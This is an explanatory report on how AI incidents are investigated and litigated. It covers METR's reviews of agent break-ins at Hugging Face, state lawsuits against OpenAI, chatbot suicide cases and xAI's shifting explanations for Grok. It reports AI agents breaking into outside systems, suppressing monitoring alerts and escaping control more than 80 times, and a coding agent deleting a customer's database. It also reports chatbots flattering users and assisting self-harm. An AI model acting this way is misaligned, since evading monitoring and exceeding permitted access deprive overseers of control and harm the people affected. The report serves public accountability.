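The transcripts were so long that the team had to use AI agents to read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, so unlike air crash investigators, the team relied on a system it was investigating to interpret the evidence. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that the model made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and might have misled the team without their noticing.

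OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account. The team was allowed to describe its terms of engagement, and wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. After OpenAI commented on the draft, the team made corrections and also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. Other investigators also show drafts to the companies concerned, and a change in tone doesn't prove that a finding was softened. But readers can't compare the drafts, so they have to trust the team's account of the changes.

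OpenAI noted in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment by Wijk and colleagues at METR had informed its analysis. The METR team had not seen the report before publication and did not vouch for it, but a reader who sees METR's name in it could easily assume otherwise.

### METR's agreements with Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR broader terms for investigating four incidents in which its Claude models got into outside systems. METR may look at transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended, and Anthropic has promised as much time as METR considers necessary.

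The arrangement was useful before METR published anything, because a company that knows outsiders will check its records has a good reason to recheck them itself. Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff found some that their first search had missed, and these led them to a fourth incident. By the time it announced the agreement, Anthropic had also withdrawn part of its July explanation.

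METR's other work for Anthropic shows how much the terms can change. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although the company removed nothing. That month Anthropic also agreed to give METR's researchers the same access to its systems as employees have. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that this raised questions about the researchers' independence.

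The next month METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help competitors, which is plausible. METR had learned more through better access, but the public still had to take much of its reasoning on trust.

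### Proposals for an AI accident investigator

Neither METR nor Redwood can investigate a company against its wishes, demand documents, or punish an employee who lies to them. Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI complained, in an article that Common Dreams quoted, that "the only people to examine this incident did so at OpenAI's discretion." They want a federal body modelled on the NTSB that could compel testimony and documents and work with groups such as METR.

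Outsiders may not learn that there is something to investigate. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic had stayed silent, no independent institution would have discovered their agents' break-ins. That slightly overstates the OpenAI case, since Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity. OpenAI also informed the European Union's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Rules that require companies to report incidents could help, but they don't give anyone the staff to investigate them.

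Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), dated 31 July, asked Congress to begin its own investigation of the Hugging Face incident immediately. Congress can issue subpoenas, but its members would be as political as anyone Carter appointed to investigate Three Mile Island and would have far less technical expertise. A July draft bill from Senator Mark Warner's office (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, but its provisions on the board cover testing models before release rather than investigating accidents.

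The closest current proposal is a bipartisan bill to create a review board for both cybersecurity and AI, reported on 18 November in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The United States tried something similar for cybersecurity alone with the Cyber Safety Review Board, founded in 2022 without subpoena power or a permanent basis in law. The board still published a severe report in 2024 on Microsoft's part in letting Chinese hackers read government officials' email. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating a separate Chinese operation against American telephone companies.

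Two years earlier, the Department of Homeland Security had proposed giving the board a firmer legal basis. *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have allowed the president, the secretary of homeland security, or the board's members, by a two-thirds vote, to order a review.

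## How legal liability shapes what companies admit

Until Congress creates an investigator with legal powers, lawsuits are the main way to make an AI company hand over evidence. The prospect of a lawsuit also affects what companies say. In the first hours after a disaster, a company's lawyers read every draft statement as something the other side may show to a jury. They give much the same advice whether or not the company has a good defence, so evasiveness is weak evidence of guilt.

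### What a court can use

American courts normally exclude hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. But the Federal Rules of Evidence let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it, including what employees said about their work while they held the job. A press release, an engineer's email, or a guess an executive made on the first day of an accident without knowing the facts can all be used this way.

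Other federal rules protect behaviour that lawmakers want to encourage:

- Repairs (Rule 407): plaintiffs can't use a repair or redesign made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect. They can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was possible if the company denies it.
- Settlement talks (Rule 408): plaintiffs can't use an offer to settle, or what the company said while negotiating, to prove that their claim is valid.
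- No-contest pleas (Rule 410): a defendant can accept a criminal punishment without admitting guilt, and later plaintiffs can't use the plea. In 1984 Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one charge over its leak tests at Three Mile Island before the accident, and no contest to six more.

The protection for repairs has gaps. Many courts still let plaintiffs use the internal report that explains why a repair was necessary. State courts have their own rules, and since 1974 California has allowed evidence of later repairs in product cases where the plaintiff doesn't have to prove negligence. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise a company to fix the fault and say as little as possible about the reason.

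Insurers and business partners give companies further reasons not to admit fault. Liability policies commonly forbid the customer to accept an obligation without the insurer's consent, so an executive who publicly takes the blame may put the company's cover at risk. A partner facing the same lawsuit can quote the admission to reduce its own share of the liability. In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko argues that a company using someone else's AI for security testing is fully liable if it goes wrong, and that suing the supplier rarely works because the contract's disclaimers tend to hold. If he is right, a company that admits its AI agent caused damage may have to pay for all of it.

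### Apologies and share prices

An apology can express sympathy, accept responsibility, or do both. On 30 May 2010 Tony Hayward said BP was sorry for the "massive disruption" the oil spill had caused in the lives of people on the Gulf coast, but he did not say that BP had done anything wrong.

California law makes the same distinction between sympathy and fault. After an accident, a victim can't use an expression of sympathy as proof of liability, but can use a statement of fault made with it. If a driver says "I'm sorry, I wasn't looking," the victim can use "I wasn't looking" but not "I'm sorry."

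Lawyers consider it safest to express sympathy without accepting responsibility, but that kind of apology may do the least to settle a claim. In *Apologies and Legal Settlement* (2003), the legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt asked people to imagine that they had been injured and offered compensation. The offer was always the same, but 52 percent were inclined to accept it with no apology, 73 percent with an apology that took responsibility, and 35 percent with one that expressed only sympathy. Many of the rest were unsure rather than opposed, and people might respond differently to a real injury.

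Shareholders and victims may want different responses from a company. Marcus and Goodman (1991), in *Victims and Shareholders*, compared how share prices moved after companies made accommodative statements, which accept responsibility, and defensive ones, which deny or minimise it. After accidents, investors preferred defensive statements, so executives could not easily reassure victims and protect shareholders at the same time. After scandals, investors preferred accommodative statements. One plausible reason is that a company can credibly dispute the cause of an accident, whereas denying widely reported misconduct prolongs the coverage. However, short-term share prices reflect what investors expected, and don't show whether the defensive companies ultimately paid less.

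### What "gross" was worth to BP

The Clean Water Act allows the government to fine a polluter for each barrel of oil spilled, and the maximum fine is much higher if the polluter was grossly negligent. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order [As to the Maximum CWA Per-Barrel Civil Penalty]* (2015), Judge Carl Barbier set BP's maximum at $4,300 a barrel for gross negligence and $1,100 for ordinary liability. BP had argued for a top rate of $3,000, which Congress set in 1990, saying that agencies had no authority to raise it for inflation.

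The other number was the size of the spill. Barbier settled on 3.19 million barrels, after leaving out about 810,000 that BP had collected. According to WorkBoat's *BP's fine for Deepwater Horizon spill could be less than anticipated*, BP had estimated 2.45 million and the government 4.19 million. The maximum penalty under each combination was:

| Barrels spilled | At $1,100 (ordinary liability) | At $4,300 (gross negligence) |
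|---|---|---|
| 2.45 million (BP) | $2.7 billion | $10.5 billion |
| 3.19 million (court) | $3.5 billion | $13.7 billion |
| 4.19 million (government) | $4.6 billion | $18.0 billion |

The finding of gross negligence raised BP's maximum penalty by $10.2 billion, based on the court's estimate of the spill's volume. The dispute between BP and the government over that volume was worth less, $7.5 billion even at the higher penalty rate. This helps explain why BP readily admitted mistakes but firmly denied that they amounted to gross negligence.

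BP kept to that position even when it admitted crimes. In November 2012 it agreed to plead guilty to 11 felony counts over the workers' deaths, one felony count of obstructing Congress and two misdemeanours, according to MPR News' *BP to pay $4.5 billion in oil spill settlement* (2012). The charges over the deaths required proof of only ordinary negligence. BP said they concerned the misread pressure test, a mistake it had already admitted in its own investigation, and that it would keep contesting gross negligence in the civil cases. It paid $4 billion in the criminal case, and a further $10.2 billion remained in dispute.

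BP lost the argument over gross negligence but never paid the maximum penalty. Stempel and Wade (2015) reported that its lawyers were expected to ask for a small fine per barrel. The company settled before Barbier decided the amount. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP* puts the Clean Water Act penalty at $5.5 billion, part of a $20.8 billion settlement. Most of the rest was for damage to natural resources and economic losses of states and local governments.

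The $5.5 billion penalty works out at about $1,700 a barrel, or 40 percent of the maximum. WGBH's *U.S. Settles Claims Against BP Over Deepwater Horizon Spill For $20 Billion* (2015) noted that the government had accepted less than it might have won in court. But the penalty was $2 billion more than the most BP could have owed for ordinary liability, so the finding of gross negligence almost certainly cost it a great deal. Anadarko, BP's partner in the well, faced only the lower rate, and Barbier later ordered it to pay about $50 a barrel.

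### The cost of saying too little

Other laws punish companies for understating what they know. A publicly traded company must not mislead its shareholders about anything important to the value of their shares, which usually includes a disaster.

In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces those rules in the United States, accused BP of misleading investors about the flow of oil. SEC (2012) alleged that BP had reported 5,000 barrels a day when its internal data suggested the flow could be as high as 146,000. The charge covered three reports BP filed on 29 and 30 April and 4 May 2010. BP paid $525 million. The 146,000 figure was a possible maximum, more than twice what scientists later settled on, so BP can't be blamed for not reporting it as the actual flow. Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, made the better point that BP had called 5,000 its "current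 estimate" while holding numerous analyses that made it look low.

BP also pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress by giving it false information about the flow. Prosecutors charged a former executive as well, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Agrees to Plead Guilty to Felony Manslaughter*. A judge later threw out the obstruction charge against him and a jury acquitted him of making false statements, so no individual was convicted of the obstruction that BP had admitted.

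The securities penalty was small compared with the sums that depended on the flow rate. At the maximum fine of $4,300 a barrel, $525 million would cover about 122,000 barrels, or roughly two days of the spill. A company that expected a low early figure to still be accepted when penalties were set might have considered that a reasonable price. The low figure was not accepted, because outsiders measured the flow themselves.

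Companies must warn investors about risks, and they often describe those risks as things that might happen. Facebook warned that someone might misuse its users' data. The SEC charged in 2019 that Facebook had kept this wording for more than two years after learning that Kogan had passed data to Cambridge Analytica. Facebook paid $100 million without admitting or denying the charge. Investors sued over similar warnings, and in November 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal without ruling on it, which let their case go ahead. A company can satisfy the disclosure rule by saying that an event happened, without accepting fault for it.

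Discovery makes concealment riskier still, since plaintiffs can obtain internal emails and compare them with press releases. Companies can get some protection by having their lawyers commission the internal investigation and withholding the results as privileged, but this doesn't always work. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have wanted such a report even without a lawsuit.

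Judges also let companies keep documents confidential during a case, and a settlement can leave them sealed permanently. The app developer Six4Three, which sued Facebook after losing access to data about users' friends, obtained internal Facebook emails that a California court sealed. They became public only because a British parliamentary committee compelled Six4Three's founder to hand over copies while he was visiting London in 2018. Few sealed documents become public this way. A confidential settlement may be the best choice for the victims who accept it, but it can deprive later victims of evidence.

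### Capped liability after Three Mile Island

If fear of ruin keeps companies quiet, limiting their losses might make them more candid. American nuclear law is a partial test of this. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the nuclear industry's total liability to the public for one accident. By 1979 the cap was $560 million. Each plant's owner buys insurance, and if damages exceed it, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the next layer of costs. The two layers now total about $16 billion. This coverage includes suppliers, so the public has less need to establish which company was at fault before being paid.

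The scheme paid people quickly at first, and Metropolitan Edison didn't have to admit anything for them to get the money. After the accident, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and later reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. In 1981 they settled the economic claims of residents and businesses within 25 miles for $20 million and put another $5 million into a public health fund.

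The health fund later paid for the cancer study by Hatch and colleagues. Steve Wing, whose reanalysis reached the opposite conclusion, complained that the court order governing the fund had restricted worst-case estimates of the radiation doses. If Wing was right, the legal settlement helped decide what scientists could ask about the harm.

Around 2,000 residents also sued over cancers and other illnesses. Under the act, a reactor's owner gives up the defence that it wasn't at fault only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". In 1980 the commission decided that Three Mile Island had released too little radiation to qualify. The residents' suits eventually failed over the amount of radiation too. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that ten residents chosen as test cases had too little evidence that they had been exposed to enough radiation to make them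 ill, and the last claims ended in 2003. By then the insurers had paid about $71 million, including legal costs.

The limit shifted much of the argument from fault to harm. A company that will pay without admitting fault has less reason to blame its operators publicly, but it still has strong reason to insist that the doses were tiny. Critics of the act also object that owners who don't bear the full cost of an accident will spend too little on preventing one. Pooling weakens that objection slightly, because each owner may have to pay for another's accident and so has a reason to care how well its competitors run their plants. Japan makes nuclear operators pay regardless of fault and sets no limit, but TEPCO still denied in court that its directors had been warned.

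The Price-Anderson Act didn't cover the ruined reactor at Three Mile Island, and the companies involved fought hard over who was to blame for that loss. The reactor's owner, General Public Utilities, sued its manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, for $4 billion. For months in 1982 and 1983, they argued in court over the Davis-Besse warning and the operators' mistakes. The case settled when Babcock and Wilcox agreed to give General Public Utilities discounts worth about $37 million on future work.

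### The states against OpenAI

AI developers have no such limit or pool, and American states began suing OpenAI in 2026. No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true.

Florida sued first, on 1 June, naming both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, told reporters that they had "ignored internal and external safety warnings", according to the Associated Press (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) sets out ten claims, including gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance (roughly, an unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety). Florida alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe while knowing that it flattered users, could encourage suicide and could help people plan violence. Its examples include a student who consulted ChatGPT before killing two people at Florida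 State University in 2025.

Some of Florida's evidence comes from OpenAI's own candid public statements. In April 2025 the company explained that one of its models had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", and Florida quotes this as an admission. Florida also treats warnings by Altman and OpenAI that AI could cause human extinction as proof that they knew ChatGPT was dangerous. Quoting the April explanation is fair, but the extinction warnings are much weaker support for the state's case, because fears about future systems are little evidence of what Altman knew about a chatbot's advice to a suicidal teenager. If the argument from those warnings succeeds, executives will have a reason to keep such fears to themselves.

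After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They argued that OpenAI had run an experimental model without adequate safeguards and might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. They demanded that it preserve all relevant records and protect employees who reported wrongdoing. Altman said OpenAI had paused training, The Next Web reported, but the attorneys general wanted the tests stopped until the company could show they were safe.

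A company must keep relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. After receiving the letter demanding that it preserve evidence, OpenAI could hardly claim that it did not expect one. If a company deliberately destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume that the records were damaging to the company.

Five of the states that signed the letter were among eight that sued OpenAI on 14 October. The eight filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, especially to parents. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa separately makes a claim about the testing of autonomous agents. Some of the states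 want to restrict self-improving AI models unless someone can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system could be perfect, and that it wanted policies for the entire industry and "not just one company". The statement also answers much of Florida's case. OpenAI neither accepted nor disputed any particular death, and it relied on later improvements such as parental controls. Federal courts and many state courts wouldn't let the states use those improvements as proof that the earlier product was defective.

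The states' cases against OpenAI are largely about what the company said. They followed an $18 billion settlement with Meta over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Penalties for false statements can grow quickly, as they did for Meta in New Mexico, and Florida can seek up to $10,000 per violation. A company can protect itself by making its products safer or by making fewer promises about them, but fewer promises leave the public with less to hold it to.

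California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-ins. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta says the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that the company's assurances about secure test environments were misleading and that its conduct is a public nuisance. He also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Yet he reports that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is one of the most damaging facts in the complaint.

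OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Like BP in 2011, OpenAI is better off if the public sees an industry-wide problem. In court, though, this argument partly helps Bonta, because if every major laboratory knew that agents might misbehave, OpenAI will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the misbehavior.

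Bonta also cites OpenAI's published findings that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Using such reports in court is legitimate, and hiding them would have been worse. But rivals that published less have given prosecutors less to quote, and if judges give no credit for openness, OpenAI's lawyers may advise it to publish less too.

### Foreseeable misuse in product law

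Under American product law, a company can be liable even if a customer broke the rules, though many companies assume otherwise. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a driver claimed that his car's steering column had worsened his injuries in a head-on collision. General Motors replied that cars aren't meant to crash. The appeals court held that manufacturers must still take reasonable care in designing cars, because they can easily foresee collisions.

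Courts in most states now ask whether the maker could have foreseen how its product was used and reasonably prevented the harm. One might ask the same of Facebook or Union Carbide. An adequate warning can count as prevention. Courts also ask whether the defect contributed to the harm, or whether the user's conduct was so extraordinary that it should count as the only legal cause.

A user's own carelessness may still reduce the compensation. OpenAI made a recognised legal argument when it blamed misuse in its answer to the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself. But terms of use that forbid an activity don't by themselves show that it was unforeseeable. They may show that it was foreseeable, since companies tend to forbid what they expect people to try.

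Florida's complaint draws on this doctrine. It alleges that ChatGPT was unsafe when people used it as intended "or in a manner reasonably foreseen", and that OpenAI should have warned of dangers from unintended uses too. OpenAI's best defence, particularly for the shootings, may be that the user was the only legal cause, because courts are often reluctant to hold a manufacturer responsible for someone else's deliberate crime. OpenAI can also argue that a chatbot's words aren't a product. A federal judge in Florida rejected a similar argument at an early stage of a 2025 case against Character.AI, another chatbot company, but higher courts haven't settled the point.

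### Duties to report AI incidents

Lawsuits begin only after someone learns of the harm. Three states have passed laws that make large AI developers report certain incidents themselves:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
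- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will allow 72 hours. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines for a first violation reach $1 million.
- Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028.

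Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. More than 80 losses of control would not meet that part of the definition if nobody was hurt. Another part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring or controls. It applies only outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The company first decides whether an event meets that standard, and if it considers the event an edge case, it has an obvious reason to decide that it does not.

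A short deadline also forces companies to report before they know the cause, and Metropolitan Edison made most of its mistakes at that stage. Early reporting is less of a problem if companies report what happened and explain it later. The public won't necessarily see the report or the explanation, because California exempts the reports from public-records requests and plans to publish only anonymised summaries.

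## How AI developers explain chatbot and coding-tool failures

California will keep its incident reports private, so the public mostly learns why an AI product failed from the company that made it. In 2025 and 2026 companies gave six main kinds of explanation, and each points to a different remedy:

- Misuse: OpenAI told a court in November 2025 that a teenager's "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death. The remedy is to enforce the rules against users.
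- User error: Amazon said in February 2026 that an outage involving its AI coding agent was the result of "user error". The remedy is to train staff or limit what they can do.
- Edge case: Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, wrote in January 2026 that "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected. The remedy is to fix that one bug.
- Rogue employee: xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" for Grok's political outbursts in May 2025. The remedy is closer control of staff.
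- Faulty update: xAI blamed a change to its code for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. The remedy is to withdraw the change.
- Acknowledged design failure: the head of Replit, which sells a coding agent, said in July 2025 that the agent's deletion of a customer's database "should never be possible". The remedy is to change the product for everyone.

A company that blames misuse, user error or an edge case can leave its product largely unchanged. But companies don't always stick to one explanation, and several changed their products while blaming someone else.

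### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and killed himself on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. They accuse the company of making design choices that put engagement ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They say ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with Adam, offered to help him write a note and drew him away from his family.

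The family's complaint, filed before OpenAI offered the edge-case explanation, contradicts it. The complaint calls the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether OpenAI had rushed out a dangerous version of ChatGPT to win the AI race. In October, the parents amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had also weakened its safeguards for conversations about suicide.

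The complaint cites two numbers from Adam's chat records: OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, and ChatGPT's replies mentioned it 1,275 times. The 1,275 mentions are weaker evidence against OpenAI than they seem, because a reply urging someone to call a suicide helpline also counts as a mention. The flags are harder for OpenAI to explain, since they mean its software had repeatedly detected the danger.

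OpenAI at first told reporters that it was "deeply saddened" by the death and was developing better ways to detect distress, but said nothing about fault (Fortune (2025)). In a blog post on the day of the lawsuit, it also acknowledged a weakness in the product: its safeguards worked best in short exchanges, and in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI did not apply this to Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT for months. It then announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and alert them if a child may be in distress.

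The company's formal answer, filed on 25 November 2025, was much more combative. It argued that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. To the extent that anything could be called a cause, OpenAI listed Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*). It also cited its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, a defense PC Gamer reported with some disbelief. The terms also require minors to have a parent's consent.

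Some of this is routine, since defendants usually list every defence they might want in their first answer because they may lose the right to raise any they leave out. OpenAI's list of five kinds of wrongful use, joined by "and/or", is a legal precaution rather than its considered theory of why Adam died.

The arguments also differ a lot in strength. The one based on the terms of use is the weakest, since the prospect of breaching a contract is unlikely to deter a suicidal teenager. The claim of "unforeseeable use" is hard to reconcile with the 200 flagged messages. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to causation, and a jury should hear about them, but the safeguards were meant to protect people with such thoughts. The 100 referrals show that a safeguard was working, but the conversation continued after each one.

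OpenAI's best argument is that Adam deliberately got round the warnings. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* says he "repeatedly disguised his intentions", for instance by claiming to be developing a fictional character. If he did, OpenAI has a point that no chatbot can know what a user intends. But the *New York Times* reported that ChatGPT gave him the idea when it offered to provide the information for writing or world-building. A safeguard is badly designed if it shows users how to avoid it, even if they then lie to do so.

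Edelson called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", including Adam, whom it faulted for engaging with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management (2025)).

Each side also accused the other of leaving things out. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the parents had quoted selectively from the chats. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, saying it wanted to limit how much sensitive material became public. By 17 December the family had chosen to keep only a select portion sealed. The parents evidently thought most of the record would help them, or at least not hurt them, though their choice doesn't prove their interpretation. In discovery, OpenAI asked for video of Adam's memorial services, a list of attendees and the names of everyone who had supervised him in the previous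 five years, a request Edelson called "despicable".

The Raines' case is still unresolved. On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, over the objections of one plaintiffs' lawyer (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026)). The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists *Raine* among them. A single judge can now handle the evidence and legal questions the cases share. The Tech Justice Law Project, which is on the plaintiffs' side, says in its *Case Update* that all the cases arise from one model, GPT-4o. If so, OpenAI will find it harder to treat each death as a separate misfortune, because every family's lawyers will be examining the same design decisions. Bernard and Hendrix counted five new complaints by private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026, in addition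 to those of the eight states.

### Character.AI's settlements

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, faced a lawsuit from a bereaved parent before OpenAI did. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company said it was heartbroken, but it also told CBS News that Sewell had rewritten some of the character's replies to make them sexually explicit. Like OpenAI, it thus put part of the blame on a dead child's use of the product. In court it argued mainly that the American constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech, which the judge declined to accept at that early stage.

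Other parents sued in Texas that December, after a chatbot allegedly told a 17-year-old that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. Their complaint called such output "not aberrational but inherent" in the product's design, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

Character.AI's actions were closer to the parents' view than its legal arguments were. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, the product's main feature. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with families in Florida, Texas, New York and Colorado. They did not publish the terms or admit liability. The settlements spared the families a trial, but no jury will now decide whether the product's design or its users were to blame.

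The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against manipulative technology, argues in its *Litigation Case Study* that the lawsuits against both companies demonstrate a systemic problem. A general-purpose assistant and an entertainment app led to similar allegations, so it's reasonable to look for a common cause, such as designs that imitate intimacy. However, lawsuits are a poor sample of chatbot conversations because they cover only those that allegedly caused harm.

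### When the user may be a criminal

A company can blame a user more easily if the user hurt someone else. In November 2026 James Gates sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife plan to poison him. He claims the chatbot fed her mistrust of him and, when she presented her questions about a poisonous plant as self-protection, answered them. OpenAI replied, "We banned this user and have provided information to law enforcement." Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill* also reports that prosecutors charged his wife with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence.

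OpenAI's reply is the misuse frame in its simplest form. The company identifies an offender and presents banning her as the remedy, but doesn't address whether ChatGPT should have answered the questions. The frame is particularly awkward here because no court has found that a crime occurred.

In such cases, OpenAI's knowledge at the time matters more than its later actions. A woman is suing OpenAI in Florida over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, and the company has asked the judge to dismiss the case. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). OpenAI may well be right if the gunman's questions to ChatGPT looked ordinary when he asked them.

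The same defence is much weaker for Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. Seven lawsuits allege that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the killer's account eight months earlier, that a safety team had urged managers to tell the police, and that the managers only closed the account, after which the killer opened another. This summary comes from the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson PC (2026), which also represents the Raines. But OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't alert the police, and Altman apologised publicly. The misuse frame calls only for banning the user, which apparently achieved nothing in this case.

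### Four explanations for Grok

xAI has used more of these explanations than any other developer, all for one product. Grok answers questions on X, the social network that Musk also controls.

In February 2025 users found that Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. In May Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3.15 a.m. on 14 May, bypassing its review process. Musk had often made similar claims, so critics suspected that the change reflected his wishes, but nobody has shown that he ordered it.

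Even if a rogue employee was responsible both times, the second incident is evidence against the company, because three months after the first, one person could still rewrite the instructions of a chatbot with millions of users. xAI seems to have accepted this, since it promised stricter reviews, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of Grok's prompts.

Outsiders could soon use the published prompts to check on xAI. In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate, which put some of the blame on users. On 12 July xAI apologised for "horrific behavior" and said that an update to the code around Grok, active for 16 hours, had made it echo extremist posts by X's users. The company stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying AI model.

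xAI deserves some credit for this account, since it identified the offending instructions and quoted them. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". But a person at xAI had written that sentence, and only days earlier the company had added a similar line to the public prompt, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. "Faulty update" suggests a technical slip. The tone was something xAI wanted, and the company had misjudged how far Grok would take it.

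By January 2026, xAI was blaming users almost entirely for Grok's failures. A new Grok feature let people edit photographs on X, and many used it to remove the clothes from pictures of women, and some children, without their consent. X announced that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Musk added that Grok "does not spontaneously generate images".

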